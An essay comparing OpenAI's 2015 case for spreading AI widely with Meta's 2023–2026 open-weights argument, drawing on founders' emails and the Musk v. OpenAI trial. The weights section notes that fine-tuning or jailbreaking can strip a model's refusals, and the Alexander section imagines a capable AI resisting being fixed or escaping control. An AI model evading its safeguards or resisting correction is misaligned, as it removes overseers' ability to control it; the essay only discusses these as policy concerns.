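# The 2015 case for distributed AI and its return in the open-weights debate of 2023–2025

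## The 2015 argument and the terms of the debate

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit AI research laboratory. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, argued that powerful AI would be safer spread among many people than held by one company or government. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta and a number of writers and programmers who distrust central control made a similar argument for releasing "open weights", which means letting anyone download a trained AI model and run it on their own machines. Meta restated its case in August 2026. Did these later defenders make the same argument as OpenAI's founders, or did they reach the same conclusion for different reasons?

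The founders were arguing about machines that nobody had yet built, while Meta already had the models it was arguing about. Comparing the two cases therefore means looking at the claims the 2015 argument depends on, not only its conclusion.

### What the founders announced

OpenAI's founders had Google in mind. In January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind, a British start-up working on general-purpose learning algorithms. AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put the price between $400 million and $500 million. In the view of Fortune (2023), the purchase made Google the company most likely to develop artificial general intelligence, a system that can match humans at unfamiliar tasks. Musk told a court in 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that Google at the time had all the money, all the computers and all the talent (The Philadelphia Inquirer,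 2026). According to pretrial evidence, he and Altman also set themselves against Facebook, which complicates any attempt to trace Meta's later position directly to OpenAI's founding.

In the summer of 2015 Altman gathered a few researchers and investors for dinner in Menlo Park, California. The guests included Greg Brockman, who had recently left the payments company Stripe, and Ilya Sutskever, a deep-learning researcher at Google. Brockman recalled in *My path to OpenAI* that two requirements for the new organization came out of the evening. It had to be a non-profit "without any competing incentives to dilute its mission", and it had to work at the cutting edge of research.

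The public announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), followed on 11 December and named Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Brockman as chief technology officer. Donors including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

"Open" had a fairly modest meaning here. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the post, did not mention trained models, and there were few to mention. They called the AI of the day "impressive but narrow", good at recognising objects in pictures, at speech and at translation. Large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text and can write, answer questions and produce code,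 did not yet exist. Brockman told Tech Brew in 2020 (*On OpenAI’s 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman*) that GPT-3, which came out that summer, was OpenAI's first general-purpose system with an immediate commercial use.

One sentence of OpenAI's launch post circulated in two forms. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the text on launch day for the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on extreme risks from technology. In that copy, AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) used the same wording on 12 December. A day later SiliconANGLE (2015) quoted the sentence without "safely", and OpenAI's website now carries the shorter version. OpenAI probably edited the post within two days of the launch, perhaps only to tidy a clumsy phrase. But the edit changes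 the commitment by removing safety as a limit on how far to spread AI, leaving only feasibility.

Altman and Musk made the argument more fully in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy for the online magazine Backchannel. Scott Alexander (2015) reproduced the main exchanges in *Should AI Be Open?*, a critical essay of 17 December. Asked to choose between many AIs and a small number of them, Musk said "We think probably many is good", especially if each AI worked as an extension of some individual's will. Altman contrasted AI that everyone could use with "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy then asked whether they would be empowering Dr. Evil if he used their work.

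Musk replied that the founders had debated this quite a bit. Altman gave the main argument. He said that people already protect themselves against the Dr. Evils among them because most humans are good and together they can contain the rest. In the same way, many AIs would "work to stop the occasional bad actors". But if one AI were vastly stronger than everything else, he argued, nobody could respond when it malfunctioned or when Dr. Evil got hold of it.

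Altman's sentence does not quite make sense as transcribed. He called it "far more likely" that many AIs would stop bad actors than "the idea that there is a single AI" of enormous power. He could have been predicting that the world will probably have many AIs, or judging that such a world would be safer. The second reading fits the rest of the interview better. On that reading, he only had to show that many AIs are safer than one, not that they are safe.

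### Six premises

This reasoning supports what OpenAI set out to do only if six claims are at least roughly true. The founders stated four of them explicitly.

The concentration premise is that the worst outcome is one actor holding AI far stronger than anyone else's. Altman's reason was that if things go wrong, "there is nothing to counteract it". Musk later argued, in an interview with Altman (2016), *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, that even a well-meaning owner of very powerful AI is a danger, since a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency could steal it. So the premise does not require anyone to think badly of Google, but it does require ranking concentration as worse than the other dangers of AI. Someone who believes that a badly built AI in careless hands could be as deadly as a tyrant's AI has no reason to accept that ranking.

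The argument also relies on the good-majority premise, that most people mean well and their many AIs will therefore contain the few bad users. In Altman's words, "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements". It is easy to grant that most people mean well, but whether their numbers will be enough depends on the technology, and Altman supported that part only by analogy with human society. Neighbours and police can contain burglars partly because a burglar does limited damage at one house at a time. If one person with an AI could do harm that a thousand decent people with the same AI could neither prevent nor repair, the majority's good intentions would not be enough. Security scholars use the term "offense-defense balance" for whether a technology, once widely available, helps attackers or defenders more.

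The access premise is that publishing AI work spreads the power that comes with it. Altman promised that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone", and in 2016 Musk said OpenAI was founded to spread AI technology. Yet Musk later said that Google's advantage lay in money, computers and talent. Papers and code may help train more talent, but they don't provide money or computers. Altman also told Levy that people who repurposed OpenAI's work would not have to share the result, so Google could combine everything OpenAI published with what it kept private and maintain its lead. Such publication gives everyone a higher starting point, but it may not narrow the gap at the top.

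The disinterested-publisher premise is that the body sharing the AI has no commercial reason to hold it back. "Because we are not a for-profit company, like a Google," Altman told Levy, OpenAI could think about what was best for humanity. The announcement makes the same link in its first paragraph, where OpenAI calls itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk still linked openness with non-profit status in his 2026 testimony, when, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said the opposite of Google would be an open-source nonprofit. He had been less firm in private. In a November 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he recommended an ordinary corporation with a non-profit beside it. Openness and non-profit status are separable, since publishing can also suit a company's business.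 But Meta, which answers to shareholders, cannot use the premise in its original form.

Two more claims went unspoken at the launch. Alexander pointed out both within the week.

One premise of the 2015 argument, the control premise, is that AI does what its user wants, so the main question is who holds it. Phrases like "an extension of individual human wills" make sense only for a tool that obeys. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described the "control problem", how to make sure that a machine far cleverer than people acts only in ways that benefit them. Elektor's *OpenAI*, a report in an electronics magazine, explained it to readers in the month of the launch. The founders also knew of the problem. Brockman and Sutskever wrote of the damage that human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly", and Altman allowed that a single AI might go "off the rails". But Altman's remedy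 for a runaway AI was a crowd of other AIs, which would work only if those AIs stayed obedient. If most of them came from the same published design, a flaw in that design would appear in all of those at once.

Musk came closest to stating the control premise in 2016. His concern about AI was that "someone may use it in a way that is bad", rather than that it would develop a will of its own "right off the bat". He still proposed a solution to the control problem, a fast link between brain and computer that would be available to anyone who wanted it. The link did not exist, but he said it would merge people with their AIs, leaving no separate machine to rebel.

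The other unspoken claim, the gradual-progress premise, is that AI improves slowly enough for many holders to stay roughly level. Brockman and Sutskever wrote of "whittling away" at the limits of narrow systems, which sounds gradual. But they also conceded that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would arrive, and the launch texts contain no argument about speed. Suppose the leading laboratory is six months ahead of the rest. If AI improves only a little in that time, the followers' systems can still act as a check on the leader's. They can't if AI goes from modest to superhuman ability within those six months, which people in the field call a hard takeoff, no matter how much everyone published beforehand.

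This premise is in tension with the concentration premise, because an AI a billion times stronger than everything else is easiest to imagine after a hard takeoff, when sharing helps least. The founders could have answered that a company with all the money, computers and talent might pull away from the others year by year, without a sudden jump. Musk seems to have seen Google this way.

### Weights, training and compute

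The access premise depends on exactly what a developer publishes, which is easier to understand with some knowledge of how AI models are made. Most current models are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as the next word, using adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). The largest models have many billions of them. Programmers start with random weights and use a procedure called training to find better ones, rather than choosing the values themselves. For each example, training computes the model's output, measures the error and changes every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂L/∂*w*, where L is the error, ∂L/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the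 step. Training repeats this over an enormous body of examples.

In a note that Brockman printed with his memoir of 2015, Sutskever explained that a sophisticated system needs very few lines of code, because the programmers write only the model and the learning algorithm and "not the end result". That end result is the weights. A laboratory can therefore publish its papers and code, as OpenAI promised to do, without releasing the weights that make the system work.

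Getting from code to weights takes compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards* cites that report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to do that many, which is why developers run thousands of chips side by side for months. Without anything like that many chips, a person cannot reproduce the model from the paper and the code. Having the weights removes the need to reproduce it, because answering a question with a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, although the biggest models still need expensive hardware to run. Releasing weights therefore gives people far more than the founders offered in 2015, which makes the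 access premise stronger in the later debate than it was in theirs.

Weights are also the starting point for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records, or a university might teach it a language that the developer neglected. Developers usually train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons, but a user who has the weights can also use fine-tuning to remove those refusals.

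An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer has also published the data and the code. Users can reach a closed model, such as GPT-3, only through the developer's website or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, refuse requests, ban accounts, quickly fix a fault for everyone, or withdraw the model altogether. The developer loses this control over weights that others have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can get past its safeguards by fine-tuning it or by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. Many defenders of open weights like the fact that a release cannot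 be recalled, because it prevents the company from cutting anyone off from the model.

Some companies release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI, long a seller of closed models, released an open-weight family called gpt-oss in August 2025.

### The quarrel over "open source"

Meta has called its Llama models "open source", most prominently in a 2024 letter by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Many people object to the phrase. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's source code under a licence that meets published criteria. The OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, considers the term imprecise for AI. Its paper *AI openness* argues that a model has several layers (code, documentation, training data, weights), that a developer can open or close each one separately, and that openness is therefore a spectrum.

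RedMonk, a firm that studies software developers, applied a definition drawn up by the G7 governments to a sample of 68 models, 28 of them closed. Half of the other 40 had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software. None of the 40 counted as open source AI, because none came with the full code used to make it. Meta had published scripts for fine-tuning Llama but not that code. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released more than most but not the whole pipeline.

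Meta's use of the term "open source" for Llama has some merit, since a programmer who downloads the model can run and alter it on a private machine, which covers much of what people wanted from open source software. But the programmer cannot see how Meta made the model or recreate it. This matters less for the 2015 argument than the heated debate suggests, because Altman's concern was whether AI would be "useable by everyone", and weights make a model usable. Still, the meaning of "open" has changed considerably. OpenAI's founders listed papers, blog posts, code and patents. Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth* reports a 2026 definition that includes weights, code, datasets, documentation, safety tools and computing resources.

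### What could confirm or refute the premises

No single kind of evidence covers all six premises. Public texts such as the announcement and the Levy interview show what the founders claimed, and Meta's letters show what Meta claimed. Private emails are a better guide to what people believed, and so is conduct, especially what a company did once openness began to cost it money. The 2026 testimony needs more caution than the 2015 emails, because Musk, Altman and Brockman were on opposite sides of a lawsuit and were recalling events from ten years earlier.

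The emails cannot show whether the good-majority premise is true. Theory can show what balance between attack and defence would make wide access protect people, but not what the balance is. Experiments can help by measuring uplift, the gain in a person's success at a task from having an AI model's help, though each covers only the models and tasks the researchers chose. The access and gradual-progress premises can be checked more directly. Developers have been releasing weights for several years, so anyone can see how far the best open models trail the best closed ones, who has the compute to run them, and what attackers and defenders have done with them. No AI in that period has been a billion times more powerful than its rivals, so the record offers only indirect evidence about the outcome Altman feared most.

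## What the founders' emails and the 2026 trial show

The founders committed to less in private than they announced in public. On 24 June 2015, almost six months before the launch, Altman proposed to Musk that the new laboratory should build the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". He did not explain why, and the control he proposed was not very distributed. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it when the best use for the world wasn't obvious. He suggested Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. He promised only "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk answered "Agree on all".

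Altman had opened the correspondence a month earlier by asking whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", and concluded that someone other than Google had better do it first. The first email therefore contained both the fear of concentration and a plan to win the race. Sharing was to be decided case by case. On 20 November Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Three weeks later he told Levy that all of the group's work would be available to everyone. The emails do not show whether that clause ever reached the bylaws, but Altman was considering a veto on publication around the time he promised to publish everything.

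### Alexander's objection

Alexander seems not to have known about the proposed veto when he published his critique on 17 December. Levy had asked Altman about Dr. Evil, who wants to do harm, but Alexander was more afraid of Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish his AI first. In Alexander's scenario, a rival, Dr. Good, understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and tests hers until she is confident in it. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good's only hope is a head start, which she might get if the best researchers join her.

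Suppose, for illustration, that testing takes two years, that Dr. Amoral skips it, and that Dr. Good's team works out the basic design three years before anyone else. If Dr. Good keeps the design secret, she finishes a year ahead of Dr. Amoral. If she publishes it immediately, Dr. Amoral finishes two years ahead of her. The good-majority premise doesn't help here, because it doesn't matter how many careful people download the design if one careless person does too.

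Alexander then argued that a hard takeoff was plausible. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but it took only a few tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He suspected that the last stretch was mostly a matter of bigger brains, in which case engineers who reached the level of a cow might get the rest by simulating more neurons. There would then be so little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody understood that there would be little point in everyone having a copy. The analogy is loose, since evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, but Alexander only needed to show that a hard takeoff was likely enough to worry about when the stakes were so high.

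He then turned to the control problem. Computers do what people tell them to, which is often different from what people meant. Google's engineers had spent years perfecting Google Maps, and it still occasionally directed drivers over a cliff. Google can fix such errors, but an AI more capable than its makers might resist being fixed. Tests on a weaker version would reveal little about how the stronger one would behave, because the stronger one would have many more options. Careful developers would therefore need a long period of testing at the weak stage, which they would lose if the work were published.

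Alexander granted that openness works, but only if AI moves slowly through the human range and stays easy to control. There would then probably be many AIs of roughly equal strength, and it would matter who held them. Even in that case he thought the gain was small. People had once feared that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google overtook it, and governments can break up or regulate a monopoly. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for the government to react, which would be a hard takeoff. If such an AI still obeyed its owner, Dr. Evil really would be the danger, and nobody should give him the research. Alexander wrote that AI should no more be open source than nuclear weapons should.

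The 2015 argument therefore applies only to the narrow range of cases between a hard takeoff and ordinary competition. Alexander was perhaps too quick to treat those cases as negligible, since a company might pull ahead year by year, and a government could itself be the monopolist. He was also fairly relaxed about tyranny, and asked whether Larry Page, Google's co-founder, would be a worse ruler than the alternatives. A reader who fears permanent dictatorship nearly as much as extinction will weigh the risks differently. But he had identified what the founders needed to show, and his essay reached them within about two weeks.

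### "Less open"

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of DeepMind, emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket. He also wrote that open-sourcing AI was not "some sort of panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the danger. He linked to Alexander's essay and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis had a competing interest, since OpenAI had just launched as a rival to his company. Altman had heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits.

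Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Sutskever did not try to refute the essay in his reply. He wrote that open-sourcing everything would be dangerous in a hard takeoff if unsafe AI turned out to be easier to build than safe AI, because it would help an unscrupulous developer "with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. He thought OpenAI would be sensible to become "less open" as it neared its goal. He explained that the name meant everyone would share in what a finished AI produced, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup" 59 minutes after Hassabis had sent his email, according to the timestamps.

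Copies that circulated from 2024 had the first sender's name blacked out. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of a newsletter that transcribes court documents, prints the exchange as a document from Musk v. Altman and names Hassabis as the first sender. The wording matches the earlier copies, including Sutskever's misspelling of "open-sourcing". The identification rests on that transcription, and nothing in the email gives reason to doubt it.

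The significance of the exchange is more open to argument. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), OpenAI's first public answer to Musk's lawsuit, quoted it as evidence that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI", ending the quotation just before the parenthesis about recruitment. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) went further, reporting that Musk had signed off on not building open-source software for artificial general intelligence. That reads too much into Musk's reply, "Yup". Sutskever had written about being less open with science at some later stage, and a one-word reply can't show how much of his reasoning Musk had taken in. Still, Musk agreed to a plain statement that the openness was temporary.

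In his email, Sutskever gave up most of the 2015 argument. He planned for a hard takeoff, so he no longer relied on the gradual-progress premise. He allowed that safe AI might be harder to build than unsafe AI, a possibility the control premise does not account for. The good-majority premise also fails in his scenario, because one unscrupulous developer is enough to cause harm. Since that developer is dangerous because of its hardware, publishing the science gives the most power to whoever already has the machines, rather than spreading it evenly.

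Sutskever's new definition of "Open" also conflicted with Altman's argument to Levy that many AIs in many hands would keep any single one in check. People who receive only the benefits of an AI, such as medicines or cheap services, cannot use them to restrain the organization that runs it. If OpenAI built powerful AI and shared only the benefits, it would be the dangerous single holder described in the concentration premise. The public would then have to rely on the disinterested-publisher premise, that OpenAI has no reason to keep the benefits for itself.

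The founders either did not notice this or did not mind. In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk draft answers for a fact checker at Wired magazine. He wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, though later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He also repeated Altman's idea that many agents of similar ability could keep a bad actor in check. Musk thought both answers sounded good. A month later Musk told an aide that the founders had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling AI. He still saw concentrated control of AI as a danger, even though he had agreed to give up the main method of preventing it.

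### What the compute estimates changed

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that "powerful ideas are produced by top people", and that big clusters of machines mattered less. If he was right, a small laboratory that published its ideas could significantly affect who held AI. By the summer of 2017 he had changed his mind. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes the emails in which he explained why.

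A large cluster had once been useful mainly for running many experiments side by side. Sutskever considered this advantage small enough that a university laboratory could compete with Google. Then several research groups learned to make hundreds of processors work together on one experiment, so a developer with a big cluster could run an experiment a hundred times larger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

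In July he and Brockman were asking for money. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used for training, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost up to $12 million, and running it for a year would cost another $5–6 million. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs, 20 times as many as he wanted for OpenAI. Spending would have to grow exponentially each year, though he believed that artificial general intelligence could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

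In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's AI work, wrote to Musk that an organization that can't compete but continues "to do research in open" might be making things worse, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman with the comment that Karpathy was "exactly right". Musk had joined Altman in announcing the premise that broad access to AI would spread power, and he now agreed that open research might do the opposite. He already had another worry about publication. In July 2017 he had sent his colleagues an article about China's AI plans and written that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

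In his July email, Sutskever also made a forecast that fits badly with gradual progress. He thought that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment might use so much compute that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He wanted OpenAI to prepare by seeking to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras. Eighteen months earlier, he had argued that an overwhelming amount of hardware would make an unscrupulous developer dangerous.

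Many of these forecasts were wrong. Sutskever expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and wrote that OpenAI would fix a well-known weakness of image-recognition systems by the end of August. The emails are poor evidence of how AI develops but good evidence of what the founders believed when they chose a strategy. By mid-2017 they believed that whoever bought the most machines would win.

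### The "AGI dictatorship"

That belief led them toward a for-profit company, because they did not expect donors to give enough. According to OpenAI's March 2024 account, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, but the founders had come to think they would need billions of dollars a year. In July 2017 Brockman wrote that Musk thought a non-profit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed.

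The founders then quarrelled over who would control the company. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, reported in August that Brockman and Sutskever had one apparently non-negotiable condition, an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk found this very annoying and told her to encourage them to start their own company. In September he proposed terms under which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that "this will change quickly" and imagined a board of sixteen on which he would have a quarter of the influence. OpenAI published the whole email, but its summary quotes the line about initial control and omits his promise to dilute it.

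Brockman and Sutskever did not trust the promise. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", said that they feared it too, and argued against any arrangement under which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". They said his intentions might change once the company was on track, but did not claim that he was ill-intentioned. Their argument applied the concentration premise to Musk, its most prominent advocate, who had said in 2016 that even a well-meaning owner of very powerful AI was a danger.

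In a less often quoted part of the email, its two writers admitted that they had not pressed Musk on control earlier because they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. This admission is the strongest evidence in the correspondence against the disinterested-publisher premise. They were the technical leaders of a non-profit that had announced less than two years earlier that it was free of any need for financial return, yet the prospect of shares had kept them quiet about what they considered the most important question in the world. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

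Musk replied within minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying or to remaining a non-profit. In January 2018 he called OpenAI's path "certain failure" and suggested that Tesla absorb it. Brockman wanted to expand OpenAI instead, and to keep it a non-profit if possible. He replied, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", which is in line with Alexander's view and hard to reconcile with ranking concentration as the worst outcome.

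Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the non-profit, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. According to the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, OpenAI had not been able to raise enough money as a non-profit. The founders, who had earlier refused to let one man control the technology, accepted investors who expected a return from it.

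### What OpenAI and xAI released

OpenAI disclosed its change of publication policy in stages. In its April 2018 charter, it still committed to publishing most of its research, but said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. Musk had seen a draft and replied "Sounds fine".

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and held back the full version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam in bulk. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was a fair test of the position Sutskever took in 2016, since OpenAI withheld a model for safety reasons and released it when those reasons looked weak.

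GPT-3 is harder to explain that way. From June 2020 OpenAI offered it only as a paid service, saying that selling access would pay for research, that few outsiders could run so large a model, and that it could cut off customers who abused it. Safety and income now both favored restricting access, so outsiders cannot tell which decided the matter. OpenAI continued to release some narrower systems, including the speech-recognition model Whisper, but it did not publish the weights of another general language model for five years.

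OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". OpenAI reportedly dropped the clause from a revised certificate in 2022, but its March 2024 account of the dispute with Musk mentions neither the clause nor its removal, so the date is unconfirmed. The clause never required much, because the words "seek to" and "when applicable" left the decision to the board, as Altman's bylaw proposal of November 2015 would have done.

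OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in August 2025, after testing what a malicious user could fine-tune it to do. Its stated reasons had changed since 2015. Altman had conceded in January, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. In the August announcement, OpenAI argued that open models help smaller organizations and poorer countries that can't afford closed ones, and that the world should build on American models shaped by democratic values. It kept the 2015 goal of wide access but not Altman's counterweight argument, which would have been odd to make because OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 as a closed model two days later.

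Musk's company behaved in much the same way. He founded xAI in 2023 as a for-profit developer. In March 2024, less than three weeks after he sued OpenAI, xAI published the weights of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters. In August 2025 it published the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year, under a licence that forbade using it to train other developers' models. By then xAI was selling Grok 4, whose weights it did not publish. Giving away old models while selling new ones is a reasonable business policy and benefits people who want a model of their own, but it preserves the leader's advantage, which the founders had set out to prevent.

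### Musk v. OpenAI

Openness was a central grievance in Musk's 2024 complaint, which accused OpenAI of having become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, Fortune reported. By the time the case reached a federal jury in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, the argument was mostly about money and corporate structure. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman broke an original understanding that OpenAI would remain a non-profit for the public benefit. OpenAI's lawyers replied that no such binding agreement existed, and that only a more commercial structure could raise the billions of dollars that advanced AI needed for computing.

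Musk testified that he had wanted an open-source non-profit as the opposite of Google. OpenAI's answer was his "Yup", which it had published in a 2024 post. His other messages give him little support. When Altman showed him the capped-profit announcement in March 2019, Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the new company. In October 2022 he texted Altman that he was disturbed by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, since he had provided most of the early funding, and called it "a bait and switch". He did not mention papers, code or weights in either message. Winning in court would not have released any of them either. According to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

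On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed him three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021, August 2022 and, for a third claim, November 2021. Musk said he had understood the extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI said someone so close to its early workings should have known much sooner, and the jury agreed.

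The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the finding and dismissed the claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (roughly, "AI's trial of the century, to be continued"), a Chinese legal commentary, explains that this settles little because of the order of questions on the verdict form. Jurors first had to decide whether each claim was out of time, and if it was, they skipped the questions about whether OpenAI had broken its trust. So they never considered whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission, or whether Microsoft had helped it to. Musk's complaint that he had lost on a technicality is a fair description, but by August 2021 it was public that OpenAI had investors, a partnership with Microsoft and a flagship model available only as a service.

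Musk immediately announced that he would appeal. He first needed a final judgment, because the court had split the case and other claims were still pending. On 19 May his lawyers asked for one on the decided claims under Rule 54(b), which lets a federal judge enter final judgment on some claims before resolving the rest. According to a Mondaq commentary written in or after August, the judge had not yet granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. The xAI appeal that made headlines in the summer is part of a separate suit over data-centre trade secrets.

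The rest of the case concerns competition. Musk and xAI claim that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals through exclusive deals over investment, licences and computing, and OpenAI has counterclaims. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about the antitrust claims, given the "fierce competition" among AI companies. In July she appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute. A court will examine the founding promises only if the parties fail to settle and Musk persuades the appeal judges that he sued in time.

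## Meta's case for open weights, 2024–2026

Meta had made no founding promise to release model weights when it began releasing them. GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* reports that the company felt left behind in early 2023, when OpenAI's ChatGPT was getting all the attention. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed opening up its language model, LLaMA. Meta's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries could use it, and that this might bring more trouble with regulators. Mark Zuckerberg sided with LeCun. He made his full public argument about power and safety more than a year later.

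Mark Zuckerberg made the case for open weights on 23 July 2024 in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which Meta published with its Llama 3.1 models. The largest had 405 billion parameters, and Meta claimed it was the first open model to match the best systems anywhere. TIME's *Mark Zuckerberg Just Intensified the Battle for AI's Future* called the letter a deft political move as well as a philosophical one, because lawmakers in California and Washington were considering limits on what companies like Meta could release.

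### What the 2024 letter kept and replaced

Zuckerberg kept the 2015 concern about concentrated power, writing that open source would ensure that power "isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Altman had feared one overpowering entity, while Zuckerberg worried about a few firms that charge for access and decide what others may build. This fear was smaller but easier to document, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sold closed models. In an interview reported in ITPro's *‘I find it a pretty big turnoff’*, he complained about people in the industry who wanted to build "this one true AI". He expected many AIs instead, as Musk had in 2015.

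Zuckerberg counted on large institutions to restrain bad actors, rather than on the number of decent people, as Altman had. He argued that as long as everyone has "similar generations of models", governments and institutions with more compute can check bad actors with less. His example was Meta's social networks, where the company's stronger AI systems catch attackers who run smaller ones. This argument depends on the large institutions being well-intentioned, but it could hold even if most people were not.

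Zuckerberg could not present Meta as a disinterested publisher either, so he explained why openness suited the company. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue". Apple controls what other companies may build for the iPhone and takes a cut of their sales, and *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’* (Shibu, 2024) reported that Meta's experience of this was a major reason for his position. If Llama became the industry standard, no rival could put Meta in the same position again. This argument relies on Meta's business model rather than its goodwill, so the assurance lasts only as long as that model does.

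Zuckerberg framed the gradual-progress premise as a business forecast. He expected AI to stay so competitive that giving away any one model would give rivals little advantage. But in a podcast that year, he allowed that open release might no longer be safe after a significant change in what AI could do, as Nolan (2025) recalled in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

### Linux, search engines and stolen weights

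The founders had talked mainly about Dr. Evil, but Zuckerberg divided safety into two kinds of harm, unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm is harm that nobody running the system wants, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice or, in more distant cases, an AI harming humanity in pursuit of a goal. Intentional harm is caused by a bad actor. He thought that unintentional harm covered most of what people feared, and that open models were safer in this respect because more people could examine them.

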